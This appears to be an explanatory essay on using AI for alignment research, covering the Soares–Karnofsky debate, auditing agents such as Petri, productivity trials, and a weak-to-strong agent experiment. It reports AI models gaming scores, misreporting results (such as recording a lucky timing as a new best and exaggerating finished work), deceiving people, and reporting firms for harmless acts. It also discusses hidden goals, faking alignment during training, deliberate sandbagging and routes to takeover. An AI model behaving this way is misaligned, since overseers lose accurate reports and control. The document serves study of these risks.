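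The commenter still gave the argument much less weight than Soares did. He thought Soares saw progress mainly as noticing and abandoning wrong ideas. In his own view, the slow part of research is finding the few useful ideas among an enormous number of possibilities.

The claim about learning order depends on what an AI can learn from human text. People pursue convergent subgoals all the time, so the text is full of examples, and an AI that understands these subgoals can predict a lot of human behaviour. Examples that reveal a real aversion to terrible acts are much rarer. Even if Alice secretly wanted to conquer the world, she would not murder strangers for their money, because that would be a stupid way to pursue her goal. An AI could therefore predict almost everything Alice does without learning that she is decent.

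Soares also thought that what an AI learns about gaining resources would hold up better in unfamiliar situations than what it learns about which acts are unacceptable. If the AI has learned a slightly wrong way of gaining resources, it can notice that it isn't gaining any and correct itself. It gets no similar signal when its idea of which acts are unacceptable is slightly wrong. Avoiding those acts also gets in the way of many goals, so the AI has an ongoing reason to find an interpretation that permits what it wants to do.

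### Success or aimless imitation

To explain how this might happen during training, Karnofsky described the AI as a collection of "mini-AIs", each of which recognises and continues one pattern. Training strengthens the mini-AIs that help the AI predict text. At first the patterns are shallow. For example, Alice says blue when someone asks her favourite colour, and when she finishes studying one neuron, she starts on another.

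Once the AI has learned all the easy patterns, it can improve further only by predicting what Alice does in situations nobody has faced before, such as when she has decoded every neuron in a model and must work out how they fit together. Soares expected one of two outcomes.

In one scenario, the AI succeeds by strengthening the mini-AIs that examine goals, gain options and remove obstacles. These mini-AIs improve its predictions because Alice does the same things. They keep working after training ends, and the AI can't go on making discoveries without them. As it works on new problems, it keeps reflecting until it has strange goals, and then it starts removing obstacles to those goals.

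In the other outcome, the AI never learns these habits. It is harmless, but it can't do the research. It does things that look like Alice's research but lead nowhere. For example, it might decode every neuron and then decode the first one again, or write at length about what it has done without getting any closer to the next step.

Karnofsky could imagine a third possibility, an AI that was stupid in many ways and reflected little but still did excellent alignment research. This seems possible if an AI can learn research habits in a limited form, such as looking for missing information in its experiments without trying to gain resources in general. Soares and Karnofsky agreed that the danger is harder to avoid if it comes from many small habits, such as keeping track of whichever resource is scarcest, because an AI is more likely to need each of them. But nobody has shown that the small habits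 needed for research add up to a desire for power.

Soares's argument is also about aims, and by the definition he accepted, an AI with bad aims is dangerous only if it is powerful too. A weaker AI could have worrying habits and still do useful research while people could stop it. The hypothetical leaves out this case because it starts with a system that can solve most of alignment alone. Leike proposed something much more modest, at least for the first round, so his plan could still work even if Soares was right about Alice's imitator.

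### Where the 85% came from

Soares was about 85% confident in his view. He said this confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game. One player describes how an AI might behave badly after training. The other points to something in the training data that would have corrected it. The first player then has to find a subtler failure, and so on. The first player, who argues for Soares's view, wins if the second can only answer with exotic and unlikely training data. The first player loses if he has to suppose that the AI learned a very unnatural concept, or if the AI could do the work people need from it before anything goes wrong.

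Soares admitted that the game was hard to judge, because the players make everything up and may disagree about who has stretched credibility further. He suspected that Karnofsky would find this answer frustrating. He also said that his much greater overall pessimism about AI did not depend on this argument, since he saw several other ways for things to go wrong.

Karnofsky thought that someone who had examined the question in more detail might reasonably be 70% confident in Soares's view, but he did not share it. He didn't think creative work required so much reflection or ambition. He also suspected that a realistic amount of training could teach an AI to avoid plainly terrible acts. Several machine-learning researchers he had talked to, including Christiano, seemed to him to have understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was far from sure of this.

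Before the exchange, he had not seen how such a harmless-looking training method could go wrong, and afterward he thought it was plausible. But 85% confidence is high for a conclusion drawn from a game in which one person plays both sides and decides the winner.

### What would count as evidence

Karnofsky proposed two observations, one that should change his own mind and one that should change Soares's. Soares liked the attempt to be explicit but didn't commit to the one meant for him. He said he could imagine clear signals of roughly this kind, but he was less hopeful of getting one because he thought much of the alignment research others admired was obviously hopeless.

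| | What Karnofsky proposed |
|---|---|
| Soares should become more optimistic if | AI systems do really useful alignment research, although developers trained them much as they did in early 2023, some of the systems still seem silly or show little reflection, and humanity is still here |
| Karnofsky would become more pessimistic if | AI is often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but has produced no comparable alignment research |

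To define "really useful", Karnofsky listed more than a dozen papers and essays, including Anthropic's recent interpretability papers and several theoretical proposals. An AI would have to be the main contributor to something at least as impressive as work at around the 20th percentile of that list. The work would also have to show the AI struggling with the problem itself and going beyond what people already knew, rather than using a clever trick to produce a similar-looking paper.

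Both observations are about whether research needs dangerous aims. Karnofsky could not think of a similar test for the claim about the AI's later behaviour, because Soares expected the failure to appear only in situations unlike any the AI had met before. Years of good behaviour in ordinary work would therefore do little to refute that claim.

### What has happened since

The best evidence on systems like the one in the hypothetical comes from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he revisited three ways that training might produce a misaligned AI. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem.

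| What might cause misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large enough model to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5%; such models have remained predictors |
| Reinforcement learning that accidentally favours a misaligned character the model can play | 10–15% | Has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
| A lot of training on long tasks in the world, with rewards for the outcome | 20–25% | The most worrying, and still mostly untested |

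Karnofsky imagined a model that learned almost entirely by predicting text. The top row favours him, because real models trained that way grew much larger without becoming agents with aims of their own. But he also assumed that prediction alone would produce a researcher as good as Alice, and it hasn't. Soares could say that the predictors stayed harmless because they never learned to do her work, so his claim that an AI researcher must be either dangerous or useless remains untested.

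Developers also train today's research agents on outcomes, rewarding them for completing tasks, which is the kind of training both men considered riskier. Hubinger worries that training an AI to run a business, for example, would over a long period reward gaining resources, building influence and avoiding shutdown. To do well, the AI would probably have to become a consistent agent with long-term goals. Most agents like that would have a reason to appear aligned during training, so that nobody changed their goals. The rewards would then no longer correct those goals, however bad they were.

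In late 2025 Hubinger thought developers had not yet done much training of this sort, though he saw them moving towards it. A research agent is somewhere in between. It may work for many hours and be rewarded based on the result, but it usually has little to gain from money or influence outside its task.

Leike is more reassured by what has happened so far. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. Anthropic removed most of the deception before releasing the model. During 2025, the growing use of reinforcement learning made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo. He now says the memo aged badly, and he sees solid evidence that developers can manage problems such as deception while they expand this training.

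Leike relies mainly on automated audits. One AI puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI judges the model's behavior. Leike calls the method very imperfect but considers it the best measure available. Good results are real evidence against the idea that outcome training soon makes models behave badly everywhere. They are weaker evidence against Soares's worry, because he and Karnofsky both expected this training to teach an AI to avoid the bad acts its overseers can see, and an AI that had learned only that would also do well in an audit.

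The observation Karnofsky proposed for Soares has partly come true. In 2026 researchers gave alignment problems to agents running on Claude models, and the agents made progress on some of them, though they sometimes gamed the score. The models also fit Karnofsky's picture of a useful system that is foolish in some respects, like the assistant that passed off another agent's guess as something it had checked. But developers had trained these models on outcomes far more than they had trained the models of early 2023. Also, an agent working on a scored task is given its aim, whereas Soares was talking about the point where a researcher has to work out what to aim for, so results from tasks without a fixed score are better evidence about his claim.

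### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the pessimistic view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, and in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They now put more weight on the problem's difficulty than on the order in which an AI learns things. They write that attempts to solve alignment directly tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to build it, and that scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. They argue that an AI that could succeed would be smart enough to be "dangerous, strategic, and deceptive", while an AI of human ability would fail, as people have.

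Their secondary argument, which is also Wentworth's, is that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. They add that the field struggles to do so even when all the authors are human, nobody is trying to fool anyone and reviewers have years to think. Even if developers can spot mistakes, sending an AI's plan back for revision until they can't find any may only produce a plan too complicated for them to follow.

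The main argument is strong if alignment needs one great breakthrough, but weaker if people can make progress in smaller steps, as Leike proposed. For example, studying how training on insecure code changes a model doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that a thousand such studies still wouldn't show how to build a safe superintelligence. An AI's success at these studies would not settle the disagreement, which is as much about alignment as about AI.

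Hubinger takes a position between the two. He thinks having AI do most of the work on the hard parts of alignment is a very good plan. But developers first have to align that AI, which may require them to solve some of the hard parts themselves. Whether it does depends on whether those problems appear before or after AI becomes good at alignment research.

### Does the research ability come first?

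Carlsmith expects AIs to become capable of top-level alignment research no later than they become capable of taking control. One reason is that an AI that escaped human control would probably need to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, so that the more capable systems it built would serve its goals. He concludes that if people lose control, somebody will probably have had an AI capable of top-level alignment research for at least some time beforehand.

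Even if he is right, the two abilities could arrive in the same model. Suppose that top-level alignment research requires a score of 70 on some scale of general ability, and taking control requires 85. If a company's successive models score 60, 75 and 90, the middle one can do the research but can't take over. If the scores go straight from 60 to 90, the first model that can do the research can also take over. Better defences might raise the score needed to take control, but only if they are in place by then.

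His reason for linking the abilities is also open to question. An AI might need to solve alignment only after it had taken control, when it wanted to build a successor. Until then it could rely on copies of itself. AI has already advanced further at hacking than at research, and an AI that combined hacking with persuasion and large numbers of copies might be able to take control while still a mediocre alignment researcher. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, but his argument doesn't rule it out.

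An AI with hidden aims might also do the research badly on purpose. An AI that can take control may not do so immediately, so it might already be able to take over throughout the period that Carlsmith expects before a loss of control.

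## AI assistants for human alignment researchers, 2024 to 2026

Soares and Karnofsky were arguing about an AI that could replace an alignment researcher. Alignment researchers have used much weaker systems as assistants, choosing the problems and judging the answers themselves. These assistants need neither the insight nor the ambition that worried Soares, but it is less clear how much they speed up the research.

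### Explanations, criticism and code

The early tools did small jobs that people had no time to do by hand. In December 2022 Anthropic tested language models on more than 150 sets of questions that language models had written. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 looked at passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to other text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real responses. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

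In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

Researchers have since tried asking models about themselves more directly. In December 2025 Anthropic trained models to answer plain-language questions about their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In April 2026 it trained add-ons that get a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning. Researchers still have to test these reports, since a fluent explanation of a network can be wrong.

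Most of the help is more ordinary. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, mostly to fix bugs and understand code. The alignment and safety staff also used it to visualize their data.

By 2026 the models could do small research tasks from start to finish. Anthropic has a private set of such tasks, adapted from its own past projects and from training material for alignment researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 on this set; a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. In daily work, though, the model failed at many tasks that such a researcher would have found straightforward.

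Mythos Preview scored 0.65, and Anthropic also published some of its failures. In one session, a user asked it to make a program run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast run as a new best, though it had noted that the typical time was higher. In another session, it wrote a long technical tutorial. The user asked it twice to check the facts and still found errors.

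### Agents that audit other models

AI has taken over more of auditing than of any other job specific to alignment research. An alignment audit is a search for bad tendencies in a model, ideally before release. It takes a lot of expert time, and auditors don't normally find out what they have missed.

Marks and colleagues dealt with the second problem in 2025 by training a model to have a hidden goal and then asking four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. But a team can audit the same model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. An AI agent can start each audit with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat the audit and measure how often the agent finds the goal.

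In July 2025 Anthropic researchers tested three auditing agents in this way. The first, an investigator, chats with a suspect model, searches the training data and looks inside the network for signs of what the model has learned. It forms a hypothesis from what it finds and tests it with more questions. In one run, a clue from inside the network suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this by asking the model for advice on related subjects.

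On the hidden-goal game, a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fix on its first idea. The researchers then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. But only four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. So either the investigators were making the same mistakes or the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer. Leike's plan to generate many ideas and pick the best could run into both problems.

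The second agent builds tests for behaviours that researchers describe to it, such as flattering the user. It writes the test questions and the code that runs them, tries the test out and analyses the results. The researchers counted a test as successful if it distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and 88% of runs succeeded. Most failures involved a few behaviours that were subtle or rare.

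The third agent looks for problems that nobody has specified. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model and picks out the worrying ones. In experiments, it found 7 out of 10 behaviours that had been implanted in models. A person has to read the many transcripts it produces to decide which ones matter. Anthropic used this agent on Claude Opus 4 before release, and several of its findings went into the published assessment.

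These rates come from favourable conditions. The researchers had used the hidden-goal game while developing the investigator, so the agent may do worse on a game it wasn't developed on. They had also planted the behaviours, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more worrying behaviours, writing code only to pass the tests and deliberately doing research badly.

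In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a larger set of practice cases made up of 56 models with hidden behaviours. An agent's success in auditing them depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour, and extra training to resist questioning made the audit harder still.

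The two studies also had different results with tools. In the 2025 study, looking inside the network was important to winning the game. On AuditBench, tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's outputs. A high success rate on one set of planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on a model with unknown faults.

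### How Petri works

Petri, which Anthropic released free of charge in October 2025, turned the third kind of agent into a tool that other researchers could use. A researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as that models will resort to blackmail to protect their goals, and describes a situation in which this might happen. Petri then goes through these steps:

1. An "auditor" model reads the description and plans a conversation.
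2. The auditor writes the target model's standing instructions, plays the user and invents any tools the target needs. If the target tries to read a company's email, the auditor makes up the email.
3. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A "judge" model scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, and brings the most worrying ones to the top of the list.

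Petri builds a simulated company, runs the models in it, reads the transcripts and adds up the results, which researchers would otherwise have to do themselves. Anthropic says that testing a hypothesis with Petri takes only minutes of hands-on work. People still choose what to look for, read the top transcripts and revise the scenarios.

Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ran from about 0.15 to 0.44, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. This lead doesn't mean much, because Anthropic designed the scoring and Sonnet 4.5's responses often included speculation that it was being tested. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional, with too few scenarios to cover unusual cases.

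The transcripts were more informative than the ranking. In some scenarios, the target worked for an invented company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then changed one detail at a time. Models reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or if the company's leaders weren't involved. But some tried to report a company for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. This suggests that they were partly following the pattern of a familiar story rather than weighing the harm. Running all these variations by hand would have taken a lot of work.

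Most changes in later versions of Petri are meant to keep models from noticing that they are being tested, since a model that notices may behave better than it normally would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes to make the simulations more realistic. In March 2026 the company introduced a measure of how easily Petri's conversations can be told apart from real ones. After Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, the project added Dish, which runs tests with a model's actual instructions and surrounding software, according to IT Brief Australia. A companion tool, Bloom, examines a single behaviour in more depth.

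The AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to build tests for Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since. Its automated audits can now detect fairly small changes. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, partly because it was more willing to believe users who said they had permission for something.

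Audits like these reassured Leike. They show that AI can do most of the labour in one important kind of alignment research, even if their verdicts are open to doubt.

### What happened when researchers used a stopwatch

None of this measures how much faster a researcher gets through a month's work with AI. The best measurements come from software developers, whose work overlaps with the coding part of alignment research. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

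Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI was saving them time, and their estimates were too favourable by about 40 percentage points on average.

Because the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, the difference is probably due to AI and not to the choice of tasks. But the trial was small, the AI models are now long out of date, and people who know a large project very well may have less to gain from an assistant. Researchers often write short new programs for a single experiment, which could suit AI better. The trial's most lasting result is probably the gap between people's sense of how fast they worked and their measured speed.

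METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

By then the method was breaking down. It depends on developers doing half their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI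 helps most. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures, and even larger by early 2026. It considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

### What staff say about themselves

The surveys give much higher numbers.

| Survey | Who answered | Gain they reported |
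|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | About 50% more productive |
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 staff | From 1.3 to 8 times as productive; average 2.5 |
| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 times the output |
| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 times the speed, but 1.4 to 2 times the value |

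These figures also cover people who are not alignment researchers, and the questions differed, so better models explain only part of the rise from 50% to fourfold.

Value and speed differ in the last row because people start doing different work when some of it takes less time. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed-up is huge, but the project hardly needed the display. METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

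METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents as a whole thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The trial studied different people and measured time rather than value, but the discrepancy is still a reason to be careful with the survey's numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

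The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview attracted the most attention. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two things the figure might mean. Staff might have needed four times as long to do the same tasks without AI. Or AI might help the company as much as if everyone did everything four times faster, including thinking and going to meetings, which is a far stronger claim. The author, who works on AI safety, guessed that the real speedup in this second sense was about 1.55x. Anthropic also expects that the true figure was somewhat lower than its staff reported.

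Anthropic also asked its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found problems with the unanimous no that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.6. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance under 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had first given a higher answer, which could only move the result toward no. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

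In Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic did not follow up with any of the respondents.

Surveys are cheap, can cover models that outsiders can't test, and are good at finding where an assistant falls short. But they ask people to make estimates about a hypothetical month, with no measured times to correct them. Claims about single achievements are easier to check. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, several Anthropic employees credited it with a major research contribution of its own. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different than it had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

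When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied on other evidence, including an internal test called CoBench. In this test, a model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. METR also tested the model and expected it to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had, but suspected that the fourfold figure had been too high.

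### Why the whole project speeds up less

A model can make some research tasks ten times faster but speed up the whole project much less. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 60 hours of writing code and running experiments. If AI makes that part ten times faster, it takes 6 hours. The other 40 hours don't change, so the project takes 46 hours and is finished about 2.2 times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the original hours by a factor of *k*, the speed-up of the whole is

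1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large *k* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2.5 in this example.

| Share of the original hours that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

For most projects, then, the share of the work AI can help with matters more than how fast it does that share. The formula can also be used to check the surveys. For a researcher's whole job to go four times faster, AI would have to take over at least 75% of the original hours, even if it did that work instantly. If AI made its part ten times faster, the share would have to be 83%.

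The formula leaves out the work that AI creates. If the researcher in the example spends 10 hours checking the AI's output, the project takes 56 hours and the gain falls from 2.2 to 1.8. The formula also treats the list of tasks as fixed. A researcher who uses the saved time to try more ideas may achieve more than the formula implies, or less if the extra ideas aren't worth trying.

Experiments need computing power as well as people, and AI assistance doesn't add any. An author at Redwood Research estimates that if researchers work *L* times faster and have *C* times as much computing power for experiments, research goes *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times faster. If *L* is 4 and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times faster. The author also attributes a third of AI progress to bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, and so estimates that AI progress overall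 would be about 1.75 times faster. With the author's guess of 1.55 for *L*, the same calculation makes overall progress only about 1.2 times faster.

The exponents are guesses, and the author considers quite different ones plausible. Anthropic also put the overall effect of Mythos Preview at less than a doubling. But it thought a doubling would take a roughly fortyfold gain, about ten times what its staff had reported, while Redwood Research's figure is a little over fivefold. The two organizations agree fairly well about the present but disagree about how close a dramatic acceleration is.

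### What still takes people's time

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from 2026, reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. As the amount of code grew, reviewing it became the bottleneck. Staff also had far more ideas and new projects than they could pursue.

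The essay lists the research tasks that people still do better: choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Staff named similar weaknesses in Mythos Preview, including judging what is worth doing, checking its own work and managing a vague, week-long task. Mythos 5.1 had fewer faults, but it still often stated guesses as facts, even when they were easy to check, and exaggerated how much it had finished. METR found Mythos 5.1 below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments, though very strong on tasks with a clear score.

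This matches what happened with the auditing tools, which took over the conversations but left people to decide what to look for and what the transcripts meant. Wentworth had expected most of the difficulty to lie in those decisions. Researchers have since given agents whole projects to run, but in the everyday work these surveys cover, people kept making those decisions themselves.

AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. The company found that this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. It could work out that figure because bugs in a popular product eventually cause failures that somebody notices. A mistaken conclusion about whether a model is honest may cause no visible failure for a long time, so it is much harder to know what share of those mistakes an AI reviewer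 would catch.

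## Nine Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents did most of a project themselves. They thought of methods, tested them and decided what to try next, while people chose the problem and fixed in advance how to score the results. The assistants and auditing agents, by contrast, did parts of projects that people were running. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call an agent that does most of a project an automated alignment researcher. Leike is one of the five authors, so the experiment partly tests his own 2022 proposal.

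### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model, called the student, with labels from a weaker one, called the teacher. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as which of two chatbot replies is better. Some of the teacher's labels are wrong. If the student learns to reproduce the labels, it will copy the mistakes and end up no better than its teacher. But the student has already learned a lot from text, and it may need the labels only to identify the task. In that case, it can become better than its teacher.

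The teacher stands in for people, and the student stands in for an AI smarter than they are. People may one day have to train such an AI without being able to reliably judge its work. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied this problem with pairs of models in 2023. Researchers can run such experiments now because they know the correct answers, which they hide from the student and use to measure how well each training method works.

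The comparison with people is imperfect. A larger model may have no reason to predict a smaller one's mistakes, but it would have much more practice at predicting human mistakes because it learned from human writing. A future AI might therefore learn what people will approve of more easily than what is true, and a method that corrects a small model's errors might not correct ours.

Researchers score a method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

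PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has recovered 19.4 points, a PGR of 0.97. PGR is negative if the trained student does worse than its teacher.

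### How the agents worked

The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They experimented on much smaller models from Qwen, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student was clearly better, the teacher still did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

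The agents worked on chat questions that asked the student which of two replies people would prefer. Half of the testing used questions like those in training, and the other half used questions from different sources. The researchers also prepared two sets of questions about whether a mathematical solution or a computer program was correct. They saved these for later because the agents kept finding ways to answer them without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge.

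Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated place on a computer where it could write and run code. Each agent also had tools for training models and the code for methods people had already tried. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. The correct answers were not in the sandboxes, so to test an idea, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. There was no limit on the number of tests.

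The researchers let the agents choose the order of their work. In early trials, the agents did worse when they had to follow a set sequence, from proposing ideas through planning and coding to a full training run. Without the sequence, an agent would often run a small experiment first to test an idea's main assumption. The agents also did worse when given a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that committed to one wasted time on it. The researchers observed these effects during development and did not confirm them in a full-scale comparison.

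### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. Their best PGR on the chat questions was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour.

This is a very large improvement, but the humans and the agents had different tasks. The humans tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the humans' code. The agents also had 800 hours, about seven times the 112 hours that two people put in by working eight hours a day for a week. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison". Nobody knows how well the two researchers would have done with 800 hours and the freedom to try anything.

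The experiment therefore doesn't show that Claude does better research per hour of work. That hardly matters for Leike's plan, since he expected AI to outperform people by trying far more ideas than they can. On a problem with a clear score, a model that Anthropic rated below its threshold for AI development produced a result that the human researchers had not.

### One of the winning methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods step by step, and the best of these scored 0.93. It uses the teacher's labels sparingly and gets most of its information from the student:

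1. Show the student each pair of replies twice, in both orders, and record the activity inside the network. Look for a pattern in that activity that picks the same reply whichever comes first. This step needs no labels.
2. The pattern sorts the replies into two groups but doesn't reveal which group is the better one. Choose the interpretation that agrees with the teacher on most of the examples.
3. Compare the pattern's choices with the teacher's labels. Use the examples on which they agree much more often in training, and nearly ignore the rest.
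4. Train the student briefly on this selection.
5. Make small random changes to the student and keep moving in whatever direction makes its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. This step needs no labels either.
6. Do all of this 16 times from different random starting points and combine the answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

The method assumes that the most consistent pattern inside the student is the one people care about, which may not be true. A student that always preferred the longer reply would also be confident and give the same answer whichever order the replies came in. The teacher's labels help prevent this only if they differ from the wrong pattern often enough. With an AI much smarter than its teachers, one very consistent pattern might be "what a person would say", and the human labels would match it almost perfectly.

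Another of the five methods trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. It scored 0.68, nearly three times the best human result, which is surprising for such a simple method. But the four methods the two researchers had tuned included a similar one, training on the teacher's confident labels. Either the details matter a great deal and the agents kept working on them until they were right, or part of the gain came from choosing whatever happened to do well on the test.

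The researchers found most of the agents' ideas intuitive and a few "alien." They report spending far less time understanding and checking a method than they would have needed to invent it. This supports Leike's 2022 claim that judging ideas is easier than coming up with them, at least for methods that people can run and measure. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink if developers keep rewarding agents only for results, because the agents may arrive at methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

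### When all the agents have the same idea

Each agent began with a different suggestion about where to look. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one suggestion, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation", which was about as detailed as any of them. A second was to use tools for looking inside the model, and a third was to give some training examples more weight than others.

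The researchers also ran a team of nine agents without suggestions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, these agents soon settled on similar ideas. Their best PGR was almost three times the human score, so a little under 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the team with suggestions. Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference may be luck.

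To measure the loss of variety, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread over categories. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. For nine agents it works out like this:

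| How the agents are spread | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Each on a different family | 3.17 |
| Three on each of three families | 1.58 |
| Eight on one family, one on another | 0.50 |
| All on one family | 0 |

Without suggestions the entropy fell quickly, as most agents moved to self-training and a few other families. With suggestions it stayed up.

The effect matters for any plan that relies on running many agents. Leike had asked what the best of a million ideas would look like, but a million agents that all try self-training would not produce a million ideas. Anthropic's auditing agents may have had the same problem, since combining many investigators helped no more than a handful of independent attempts would have.

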